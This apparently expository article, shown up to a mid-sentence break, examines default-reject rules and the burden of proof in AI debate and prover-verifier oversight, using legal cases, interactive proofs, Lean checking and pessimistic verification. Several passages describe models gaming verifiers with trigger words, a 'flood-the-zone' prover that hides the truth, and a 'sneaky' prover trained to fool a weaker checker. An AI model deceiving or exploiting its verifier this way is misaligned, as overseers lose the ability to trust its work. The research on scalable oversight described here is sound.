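# Default-reject rules and the burden of proof in AI debate and prover-verifier protocols

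## What it means for a claim to fail by default

Under a default-reject rule, a claim fails unless the party making it shows that it is right. Criminal courts apply such a rule, so the defendant goes free if the prosecution does not prove its case. In AI safety, the rule is part of work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully check. In some proposals, a strong but untrusted AI, the prover, tries to convince a weaker but trusted verifier, which may be a smaller model or a person. In others, two AIs debate each other and a weaker judge decides. In both cases, the designer must choose a default ruling, the verdict that stands if the argument ends without settling the matter.

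Suppose an AI agent submits a 4,000-line change to the software a bank uses to move money between accounts. The agent claims that the change does what the bank asked for and opens no security hole. The reviewer, a weaker model or a human engineer, has one afternoon to check it. By the end, the reviewer has found no flaw but has also failed to understand about a third of the code. Someone must now accept or reject the claim. A referee with a 60-page AI-written proof is in much the same position.

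Reviewers at software companies face milder versions of this every day. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools and found that, once agents were writing code, reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Handing the review to another AI does not obviously help. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, and those who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. (The most overloaded reviewers may, of course, be the ones who turned to AI.)

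The bank's reviewer can accept a faulty change (a false acceptance) or reject a good one (a false rejection). False acceptances tend to come to light, since a hole in payment software eventually costs somebody money, but false rejections mostly stay hidden because nobody runs the rejected code. Computer scientists call protection against false acceptance soundness, which means that no prover can get a wrong claim accepted except with small probability. They call protection against false rejection completeness, which means that an honest prover can get a right claim accepted.

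Verifiers already in use differ in the kinds of errors they make. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of the automatic verifiers that developers use to train language models. On one set of mathematics problems, a program that compared final answers with an answer key by fixed rules rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of incorrect ones. Software tests tend to err towards acceptance. On 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

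### Burden and standard of proof

Courts have had to choose between these errors for centuries. Lawyers divide the choice into the burden of proof, which determines who loses if neither side establishes anything, and the standard of proof, which determines how convincing the support must be for the claim to succeed.

The burden of proof can decide a case by itself. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2005), the parents of a boy with learning disabilities challenged the schooling a Maryland county had offered him. The hearing judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents, and ruled for the county. After a federal court moved the burden to the county, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, following the ordinary rule that whoever asks a court for a change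 loses if they fail to prove their case.

By that reasoning, the burden at the bank falls on the AI, because it proposes changing the software. The parents in Maryland argued that nobody should have to prove facts that only the opponent knows, which would also put the burden on the AI. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their argument, noting that the law already gave parents access to the school's records and to an independent expert. The bank's reviewer has the records, in the sense that the reviewer can read all 4,000 lines, but it is much less clear whether the reviewer has an expert who can match the author.

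In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how strong the evidence must be before a state can commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. A standard of proof, the Court wrote, serves to "allocate the risk of error between the litigants". In an ordinary suit over money, the plaintiff need only show that the claim is more likely true than not (a preponderance of the evidence), so the two sides share the risk about equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so it takes on nearly all of the risk. For commitment, the Court required an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence. It thought a preponderance was unfair to the patient, who had far more to lose from a mistake than the state did. But it also thought the criminal standard was too high, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never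 meet it, and people who badly needed treatment would go without. An AI protocol has the same problem if an honest prover cannot meet its standard, because it then rejects good claims along with bad ones.

### Where to set the threshold

Given the costs of the two errors, a short calculation yields the standard. Let p be the probability that the change is correct, given everything the reviewer has seen. Write A for the cost of a false acceptance and R for the cost of a false rejection. Accepting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Rejecting goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × R. Accepting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × A < p × R, which rearranges to

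p > A / (A + R).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives an equivalent derivation for criminal trials, where the two errors are convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one.

Suppose accepting a faulty change would cost the bank nine times as much as rejecting a good one, so that A = 9 and R = 1. The threshold is then 9/10, or 0.9. The bank should therefore reject a change with a 0.8 chance of being correct, even though it is four times as likely to be right as wrong. Accepting it would cost 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 on average, while rejecting it would cost 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold drops to 0.5, the civil standard. A fuller formula would also include the benefits of correct decisions.

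The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading a threshold of 0.9 as a guarantee of nine false rejections for every false acceptance, because the ratio depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a reviewer assigns accurate probabilities to 1,000 changes. If 900 of them are at 0.85 and 100 at 0.95, the bank can expect 765 false rejections and 5 false acceptances. If 900 are at 0.95 and 100 at 0.2, the bank can expect 20 false rejections and 45 false acceptances with the same threshold.

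The formula also doesn't restrict where p comes from. If 95 percent of this AI's earlier changes turned out fine, a reviewer could set p at 0.95 and accept the next one unread. Legal philosophers discuss a similar case in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and there is no other evidence. Each prisoner is guilty with probability 0.99, yet most people would not convict one of them on that figure alone. Philosophers disagree about why. Dahlman argues, as the encyclopedia reports, that a verdict based only on statistics comes out the same whether the person behaved well or badly, so it gives nobody an added reason to behave well. This argument carries over rather well to an AI whose changes are accepted unread. A default-reject rule therefore needs both a threshold and a burden on the prover to support the particular claim.

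### What happens to an unsettled claim

At the end of the afternoon, the reviewer at the bank puts p at 0.7, and a default-reject rule keeps the change out. Given what the bank loses from each kind of error, this is the right decision, because rejecting has an expected loss of 0.7 and accepting has one of 2.7. But the rule also keeps out every correct change that the AI could not clearly show to be correct in an afternoon.

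A default-accept rule lets the claim stand unless someone refutes it. In AI protocols, this is usually the job of a critic, an AI that argues against the proposed answer. Such rules exist in law too. Under the "true doubt" rule, people claiming benefits for black lung disease, among others, won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1994 in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*.

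Automated code review often works as a default-accept rule in practice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the AI reviewer that OpenAI runs on its own code and its customers'. They want it to raise a problem only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

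Here "correct" refers to the objection, so the burden of proof has moved from the code to the objection. The reviewer doesn't mention a suspicion that is probably mistaken. It comments on 36 percent of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent and says nothing about the rest. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. It can't be a guarantee, because it means only that the reviewer found no objection worth raising.

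The remaining option is to make the judge choose between two answers, each defended by an AI. The answers can be "safe" and "unsafe", or two rival versions of the change. With "safe" against "unsafe", this amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so at p = 0.7 the change goes in, however much worse a security hole would be than a delay. With two rival versions, the judge may have to choose between two faulty ones. Forced choice also leaves the judge without a good option when the AIs produce an obfuscated argument, one that both AIs can recognize as wrong although neither can find the error.

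Rejecting a claim does not assert its opposite. The claims "this change is safe" and "this change contains a security hole" can both fail if nobody has proven either one. A designer therefore has to choose carefully which claim must be proven. If the AI must show that the change is safe, the system rejects the change when the evidence is inconclusive. If the critic must show that it is dangerous, the system accepts the change on the same evidence, and the designer has built a default-accept rule, perhaps without noticing.

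A protocol could use a third verdict, "undecided", for such cases, much as Scottish criminal courts used "not proven" for centuries. "Not proven" acquitted the accused exactly as "not guilty" did, and it drew persistent criticism for confusing juries and denying victims a sense of closure, according to Scottish Business News' *Scotland's not proven verdict scrapped in landmark justice reform*. It was abolished for new trials from 1 January 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*.

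An "undecided" verdict matters only if it leads to something other than accepting or rejecting. At the bank, it could send the change to a specialist. Suppose the specialist is always right and consulting one counts as a loss of 0.5 on the bank's scale. Accepting has a lower expected loss than that when (1 − p) × 9 < 0.5, which means p above about 0.944, and rejecting does when p is below 0.5. Anything in between goes to the specialist, including the change at 0.7. If consulting the specialist counts as a loss of 0.9 or more, the bank has no reason to use the "undecided" verdict. This is the more likely case if AI agents write code faster than specialists can read it.

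### When the verdict is also a reward

In training, a verdict on one case also affects later cases. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, each attempt is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When a verifier does the scoring, an accepted attempt earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. One common algorithm calculates each attempt's weight by subtracting the average score for all attempts at the same task and dividing by the standard deviation. If the verifier accepts one attempt in four, that attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each. If it accepts all four or none, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A verifier that rejects everything therefore never makes a false acceptance but is useless for training.

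The algorithm uses only the verdict, so a false acceptance strengthens whatever produced it. In a rough legal parallel, Kaplow (2012) argues in *Burden of Proof* that courts should set the required strength of evidence by its effect on how people behave beforehand, because the prospect of liability deters harmful acts and the prospect of mistaken liability discourages harmless ones. On this view, the best threshold can differ a good deal from the one that balances the errors in the case at hand.

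Rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones have different effects in training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums of long decimal numbers, where the true answer is easy to compute, and planted faults in the verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and took longer to reach about the same accuracy as with a faultless verifier. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at a lower level. When the word was "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy then ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a faultless verifier. The rate of false acceptances at the start of training predicted the damage poorly, because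 a rare fault becomes common once the model learns to trigger it.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered comparison of training on ordinary programming tests, which pass some wrong programs, with training on repaired ones. The average effect on new problems was small. The share of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat throughout, so the models did not learn to seek out the gaps in the tests. It seems unwise to count on the same result when a much stronger prover faces a weak verifier.

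This seems to be a good argument for leaning towards rejection during training, and Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks when training a model to write code. They want the opposite from the reviewer that people see, since engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. But the models in the arithmetic experiment could escape a false rejection by switching format, and a model can't do that when the only justification for its correct answer is too hard for the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite one verifier that rejected 49 percent of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest. Strict checks can also distort what the code-writing model learns, and Trębacz and colleagues expect this to produce overly cautious or stylised code written to satisfy the checker.

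## Asking for a proof: what the verifier must guarantee

A designer who puts the burden of proof on an AI must decide what counts as proof. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation different problems need, have worked on a strict version of this question since the 1980s. They ask how a slow but trusted computer can check the claims of a much more powerful, untrusted one. Their answer is the interactive proof, in which the powerful computer, called the prover, makes a claim. The trusted computer, called the verifier, questions the prover over one or more rounds and then accepts or rejects the claim.

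### Completeness and soundness

The prover may have unlimited computing power, but the verifier must run in time polynomial in the length of the input (n², for example, but not 2ⁿ). The verifier may also toss coins. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) requires a proof system of this kind to have both completeness and soundness.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives these conditions for a prover that answers questions. Let x be the question, F(x) the correct answer, V the verifier, and s the soundness error, a small number.

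- **Completeness:** there exists an honest prover P* such that, for all x, Pr[V accepts F(x) from P*] = 1.
- **Soundness:** for all provers P, all x and all y ≠ F(x), Pr[V accepts y from P] ≤ s.

Completeness requires only one good prover, and the designer can write its program. Soundness has to hold against every prover, including those nobody has thought of yet and any that have read the verifier's code. Testing the verifier against a thousand dishonest provers can't establish soundness, so someone has to prove it by analysing the verifier.

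Soundness must hold against all provers, including one that sends nothing. If the verifier accepted some false claim whenever it received no reply, a silent prover could get that claim through, and soundness would fail. The same is true for a prover that runs out of time or sends a malformed answer. The verifier could safely accept silence only for claims it already knows to be true, and it needs no prover for those. So it has to treat silence, timeouts and malformed answers as grounds for rejection, which puts the burden of proof on the prover.

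In theory this strictness does no harm, because the honest prover is assumed never to run out of time or garble a reply. A real AI may well do both while being right about the answer. Amit and colleagues point out that classical proof systems guarantee nothing for an "almost honest" prover, so one wrong symbol in an otherwise good proof can make the verifier reject a true claim.

### Proving that two graphs differ

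The best-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. If they are isomorphic, the prover can send the relabelling, and the verifier can check that the lines match. The prover has no equally obvious way to show that no relabelling works. Large graphs have far too many relabellings to list, and when Goldreich and colleagues wrote, nobody knew of a short written proof that works for every non-isomorphic pair.

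They found an interactive one. For example, suppose two graphs each have four points and three lines. In one, the "row", the lines join the points one after another, and in the other, the "star", all three lines meet at one point. The prover claims that the graphs are not isomorphic, and each round goes as follows.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin and picks the row on heads or the star on tails.
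2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers "row" or "star".
4. The prover passes the round if its answer matches the coin.

Here the claim is true, and the prover passes every time by looking for a point where three lines meet. (So could the verifier, with graphs this small. The prover earns its keep when the graphs are large and look alike.)

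Now suppose the claim is false because both graphs are rows with different labels. Shuffling either one produces any given graph with the same probability, so the graph that the prover receives contains no information about the coin. Even with unlimited computing power, the prover passes with probability 1/2. If the verifier demands twenty correct answers in a row, with a new coin flip and shuffle each time, a false claim passes with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, while a true claim still always passes.

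The verifier can repeat rounds here without rejecting true claims only because the honest prover never fails a round. If the prover failed 5 percent of the time, it would pass all twenty rounds with probability 0.95²⁰, about 36 percent, and the verifier would reject nearly two in three true claims.

The protocol also depends on the coin staying secret, since a prover that could see it would always answer correctly. Without coins, an interactive proof would reduce to an ordinary written proof, because the prover could predict every question and write out the exchange in advance. Secrecy matters less in general than it does here, because Goldwasser and Sipser showed how to convert any interactive proof with secret coins into one with public coins by adding two messages.

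### Answering both "yes" and "no"

If the prover fails a round, the verifier rejects the claim that the graphs differ. This does not show that they are the same, because the prover may have been right but made a mistake. To prove that they are the same, the prover has to send a relabelling, which requires a different check. Goldreich and colleagues point out more generally that a proof system for one answer does not by itself provide one for the opposite answer. A protocol meant to answer "yes" or "no" therefore needs a checkable proof for each.

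In theory, both proofs exist for a huge range of questions. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) explains that every claim a computer could decide with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it took, has an interactive proof. A computer that can decide a claim can also decide its opposite by flipping the result, so the opposite has an interactive proof too. But the honest prover may need an astronomical amount of time, so this is little help to a designer with a real AI.

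At the bank, a prover can show that a change to the payment software contains a security hole by supplying an input that moves money without permission, which the reviewer then runs. To show that there is no hole, the prover must rule out every possible input. If the designer only gives the reviewer a way to run supplied inputs, the reviewer can never confirm that a change is safe.

### Models that learn to prove their answers

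Completeness guarantees that an honest prover exists, but not that training will produce it. Amit and colleagues studied how close training can get. They call a model self-proving if it answers a question and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. Their verifier is an ordinary program whose soundness a person has proved. (Other researchers train the verifier as well, and generally give up that proof when they do.)

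A model is β-self-proving if, for a question drawn at random from some distribution, the verifier accepts the model's answer with probability at least β. The probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is at most s, so the model must be right with probability at least β − s. If β is 0.96 and s is 0.01, the model answers at least 95 percent of questions correctly.

The number β is an average, so a model can fail to prove its answer to any particular question, but soundness holds for every question. Amit and colleagues imagine a student, Bob, whose AI model scores 90 percent on algebra tests and answers "42" to his question. Bob can't tell from the score whether this answer is wrong, but he can trust it if a sound verifier accepts the model's proof that it is correct.

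Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate records of exchanges that ended in acceptance, which requires an honest prover or another source of good proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the reward is the verifier's verdict on the model's own answers and proofs. This method needs no examples, but it can't start from a model that never convinces the verifier, so they suggest beginning with imitation.

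They tested both on a single small task, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53. As proof, the model must supply two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier makes two checks:

- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53;
- 53 divides both 212 and 159.

A wrong answer always fails one of the checks. For example, 1 divides both 212 and 159, but any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is itself a multiple of 53, so no such sum can equal 1. 106 equals 2 × 212 − 2 × 159, so it passes the first check, but it doesn't divide 159. The soundness error is therefore zero. The honest prover, which runs the extended Euclidean algorithm, always succeeds.

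Amit and colleagues trained models with 6.3 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers. The last column of the table is the difference between the two columns before it. Since this verifier never accepts a wrong answer, that difference is the share of all answers that were correct but failed verification.

| Training | Correct | Correct and proved | Correct but rejected |
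| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

A flawless verifier, paired with a model that was nearly always right, still rejected almost two in five correct answers because the model failed to prove them. Showing the model the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm during training removed most of these false rejections, and models trained this way also completed some proofs that took more steps than they had been shown. Reinforcement learning helped too, but slowly. That run started from a weaker model, which proved either 40 or 48 percent of its answers (the paper gives both figures), and took a month and four days on one graphics processor. Each run with intermediate steps took about 75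 minutes.

It is hard to know how much of this carries over to large models and difficult claims, because each model learned to satisfy one verifier for one kind of question, on a task where a fast honest prover can generate any number of examples. Reinforcement learning from automatic verifiers has since become a standard way to train large language models, but Paradise notes that the verifiers in use have rarely been provably sound.

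### Lean, the strictest checker in regular use

Mathematicians have a checker for a very wide range of claims. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. An author who can't fill a gap may write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will give a warning and process the rest of the file.

*Ax-Prover* (2025), which describes a team of AI agents that write Lean proofs, shows how to build a default-reject rule on top of this. A separate verifier passes a proof only if Lean reports no errors and the file contains no "sorry" or its equivalent. The agent that writes the proofs has the same checking tool, but it sometimes runs out of steps and hands in an unfinished proof, or stops early with errors still in the file. The separate verifier catches both cases and counts them as failures.

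In November 2026 this kind of checking settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people announce proofs of it every year and almost all are wrong. Mathematicians therefore had good reason to put the burden on anyone announcing a new proof. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, met that burden with a proof made with Claude, the company's AI model. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. According to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

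No referee could have read that in a year. Yet the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof the next day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their statement of "full confidence" that it was correct. At about the same time, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written in ordinary mathematical prose. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. A reader has to find the mistake in a written draft before it is ruled out, whereas Lean automatically rejects a file with a gap.

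Lean's verdict covers less than people sometimes assume. Torres reports that the maintainers' checks matched four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the middle two. A person has to judge whether the formal statement matches the informal one, because that depends on what the statements mean. For example, Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but the next day the maintainers certified Mathlib's statement of the ordinary Riemann Hypothesis, which is a narrower claim.

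A mismatch can be easy to miss. Suppose the bank wants a proof that no transfer leaves an account with a negative balance, and someone writes the formal version with balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number is negative, and Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when it subtracts natural numbers. The theorem is then true of any payment software, so Lean would correctly accept the proof even for software that lets a customer with 3 euros withdraw 5.

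It is safest for someone other than the prover to settle the statement before the prover starts. The Riemann hypothesis was a good case because the statement is short and Mathlib already contained it. Reading the statement and the definitions behind it is a far smaller job than reading 17 million lines. "This change does what the bank asked for" is a bad case because the bank probably asked for it in a vague email. Lean also rejects every correct argument that nobody has translated into Lean, including most of the arguments people rely on at work.

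### When the checker makes mistakes

For everything else, the verifier is a person or a language model reading ordinary text. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most research on verifying AI answers either uses the verifier for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. If the checker can err, nobody can prove soundness in the old sense. Researchers can measure how often the checker misses errors on average in a set of test cases, but a prover that searches for the kinds of errors it misses may get them accepted much more often.

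One remedy is to write the default ruling into the checker's instructions. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for proofs in theoretical computer science, tells its AI verifier to lean towards rejection when in doubt. Any step the argument depends on needs a positive justification, however routine it looks, and even a "minor" concern about such a step means rejection. These instructions tell the model what to do when it has a doubt, but they can't make it notice an error it would otherwise miss.

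Another remedy is to ask several times and reject if anyone objects. Suppose each of five graders catches a flaw in a faulty proof with probability 0.6 and wrongly objects to a correct proof with probability 0.05. If their mistakes are independent, then:

- all five miss the flaw with probability 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01;
- at least one objects to a correct proof with probability 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

A single grader would miss 40 percent of faulty proofs and reject 5 percent of correct ones. If five independent graders must all accept a proof, misses fall to about 1 percent, but false rejections rise to about 23 percent. Repetition did not increase false rejections in the graph protocol, but here every extra grader is another chance to reject a correct proof.

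Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what share of proofs are faulty. Under the bank's costs, a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection. If half of the submissions are faulty, the expected loss per submission is about 1.83 with one grader and about 0.16 with five. If only 1 percent are faulty, the loss is about 0.09 with one grader and about 0.22 with five, so the stricter rule is worse. The two rules break even when roughly 5 percent of submissions are faulty.

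A majority vote among the same five graders cuts false rejections to about 0.1 percent, but it still misses 32 percent of the faulty proofs. It does worse on subtle errors. If each grader has a 20 percent chance of spotting a certain flaw, at least one of the five will spot it 67 percent of the time, but a majority will do so only 6 percent of the time.

With more graders, the designer can set a threshold between these extremes. If twenty independent graders vote and five objections are enough to reject, the original flaw gets through about 0.03 percent of the time and a correct proof fails about 0.3 percent of the time. But the subtle flaw, which each grader has a 0.2 chance of catching, still gets through 63 percent of the time.

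### Pessimistic verification in practice

AI systems that write mathematical proofs already use any-objection rules. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that accepts a solution to an International Mathematical Olympiad problem only if it passes all five runs of a verifier. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested such rules in isolation. They confirmed that majority voting was close to useless for finding errors, while rejecting a proof on any objection kept improving the results as they added readings.

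Their best version, progressive verification, has a model read the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and reject the proof as soon as any reading finds an error. They tested it with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. With one ordinary reading, the model accepted 91.7 percent of the correct proofs and caught about 66 percent of the faulty ones (calculated from the paper's combined score). With progressive verification, it caught 81.6 percent of the faulty proofs but accepted fewer of the correct ones, 85.0 percent.

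Misses therefore fell from about 34 percent to 18 percent, and false rejections rose from about 8 percent to 15 percent. At the bank's costs, that trade is also worthwhile once about 5 percent of proofs are faulty. But the gain is much smaller than independent readings would bring. A flaw can get up to three readings under this scheme, and if those were independent and each as good as the first, they would miss only about 4 percent of faulty proofs. Some proofs may have been too short to split, but the more likely explanation is that a model that overlooks an error once tends to overlook it again.

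The same happens when the prover and the verifier share a mistake. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma that both accept would pass through its protocol undetected. It adds that a verifier's failure to break a claim does not certify the claim.

Huang and colleagues reviewed some of the false rejections by hand. These were proofs that the human graders had marked correct but the AI verifier had rejected.

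| Verifier | Cases reviewed | Baseless objection | Minor slip | Serious error in the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

In half of the GPT-5-mini cases, the verifier was right and the human graders had missed a serious error. Huang and colleagues had an interest in this result and looked at few cases. If it holds, though, the true rate of false rejections from pessimism is well below 15 percent for strong models. For the weakest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly all the objections were nonsense. An any-objection rule lets a single grader reject a proof, so it suits graders that rarely object without reason.

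Some systems add an appeal to filter out bad objections. In the olympiad pipeline, a review step can delete mistaken objections. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) is stricter. Its method rewrites a proof into separate components and checks each one. A reviewer may then dismiss an objection only by quoting a passage of the original proof that supplies what the rewritten version lacked, not by arguing that the objection is bad mathematics.

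The appeal is this narrow because every mistaken reversal lets a faulty proof back in. If a review overturned three quarters of the five graders' mistaken objections and a tenth of their sound ones, false rejections would drop from 23 percent to 6 percent, and misses would double from 1 percent to 2 percent. With the bank's costs, that review would be worthwhile unless most submissions were faulty. It would stop being worthwhile if the prover learned to write persuasive appeals.

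A rejected proof can also go back to the prover for another attempt, so a false rejection takes extra computing time but doesn't necessarily lose the claim. Huang and colleagues tried this on the six problems of the 2025 olympiad with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The model scored 13 points out of 42 when it answered directly, 17 when it revised until twelve parallel readings found no error, and 22 when it revised under progressive verification. Progressive verification used about a quarter less computing than the twelve readings, but still more than seven times as much as answering directly. These are single runs on six problems, so the exact scores don't mean much. On the fifth problem, the model's score fell from 6 points to 4 under both revision rules. In a separate test by Huang and colleagues on twelve harder problems, the model's accuracy rose overall, but it replaced some correct solutions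 with wrong ones during revision.

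## Training a prover to write answers a weaker verifier can check

A prover that revises its proof until a grader stops objecting may be left with errors the grader overlooks. One response is to train the grader as well. In a prover-verifier game, one neural network learns to convince another, the verifier, which learns which answers to reject. Any soundness the verifier has comes from practice against provers that try to fool it.

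### The game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The prover reads the question and sends one message. The verifier reads the question and the message, then gives a probability q that the answer is "yes". Training rewards the verifier for being right and the prover for getting a "yes", whatever the truth:

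- the prover's loss is always −log q;
- the verifier's loss is −log q if the true answer is "yes" and −log(1 − q) if it is "no".

When the true answer is "yes", both networks gain by cooperating. When it is "no", the prover can gain only by deceiving the verifier.

Their simplest test case has one hidden bit, x, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prover sees the bit and always argues that it is 1. It can send the message "1" only if x is 1 and the message "0" only if x is 0, but it can send any of several vague messages in either case. The message "1" therefore proves that x is 1. A good verifier answers "yes" to "1" and "no" to every other message, including the vague ones. This is a default-reject rule, which the verifier has to learn here.

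### Who commits first

Whether the networks learn the rule depends on which of them has to settle on a strategy first.

Suppose the prover goes first. If it sends "1" whenever it can, the verifier soon learns to tell the two cases apart. If the verifier then gives the right answer probability 0.99 each time, the prover's average loss is ½ × (−ln 0.99) + ½ × (−ln 0.01), or about 2.3. If the prover instead sends the same vague message in every case, the verifier can only guess, giving each answer probability 0.5, and the prover's loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The prover therefore does better by never proving anything, even when it is right. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of burying the truth in noise.

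If the verifier goes first, it can commit to answering "no" to everything except "1". The prover's best reply is then to send "1" whenever x is 1, since nothing else will get a "yes", and when x is 0 it has no way to get one. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, chooses its best strategy knowing that the other, the follower, will respond with whatever suits the follower best. Anil and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the two networks have a complete and sound protocol exactly when they are in such an equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

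If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The good protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends noise. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can simply choose "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right for that question, and learn nothing about checking.

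| Order of moves | What equilibrium gives |
| --- | --- |
| Verifier commits, then sees the question; prover commits before or after the question | A reliable protocol |
| Both commit at once, then see the question | A reliable protocol, or a verifier that ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then verifier, then both see the question | A prover that reveals nothing |
| Verifier sees the question before committing | A verifier fitted to one answer |

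Computing a true Stackelberg equilibrium for neural networks takes a lot of computation. Anil and colleagues instead updated the two networks in turn, then tested whether the trained verifier could have been the leader in such an equilibrium. In one test, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. In another, they skipped the prover and adjusted the messages directly to get a "yes". High accuracy during training wouldn't have been enough, because the verifier might have learned to recognise a quirk that appears only when the prover is arguing for a falsehood, and further training could remove that quirk.

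They ran these attacks on a visual puzzle, a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares that hides a plus sign. The verifier must say which colour the plus is, but it can see only part of the grid and relies on the prover to tell it where to look. The verifier still accepted every true claim, and its score for resisting false ones was 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the adjusted messages. (The paper calls this score precision in one place and specificity in another.) A verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover scored zero, because its training included no false claims and so gave it no incentive to check.

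### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the prover-verifier game to language models. At OpenAI, they used models from the GPT-4 family, and in the main run the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The task was grade-school maths word problems, including 100,000 generated by ChatGPT. The prover wrote a full solution, and the verifier scored how likely it was to be right.

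A single prover model plays two roles, and the prompt specifies which one. In both roles it should write solutions that convince the verifier, but the helpful prover's solutions should be correct and the sneaky prover's incorrect.

1. Kirchner and colleagues collect solutions from the original prover and, after the first round, from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. A program labels each by comparing its final answer with an answer key.
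2. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
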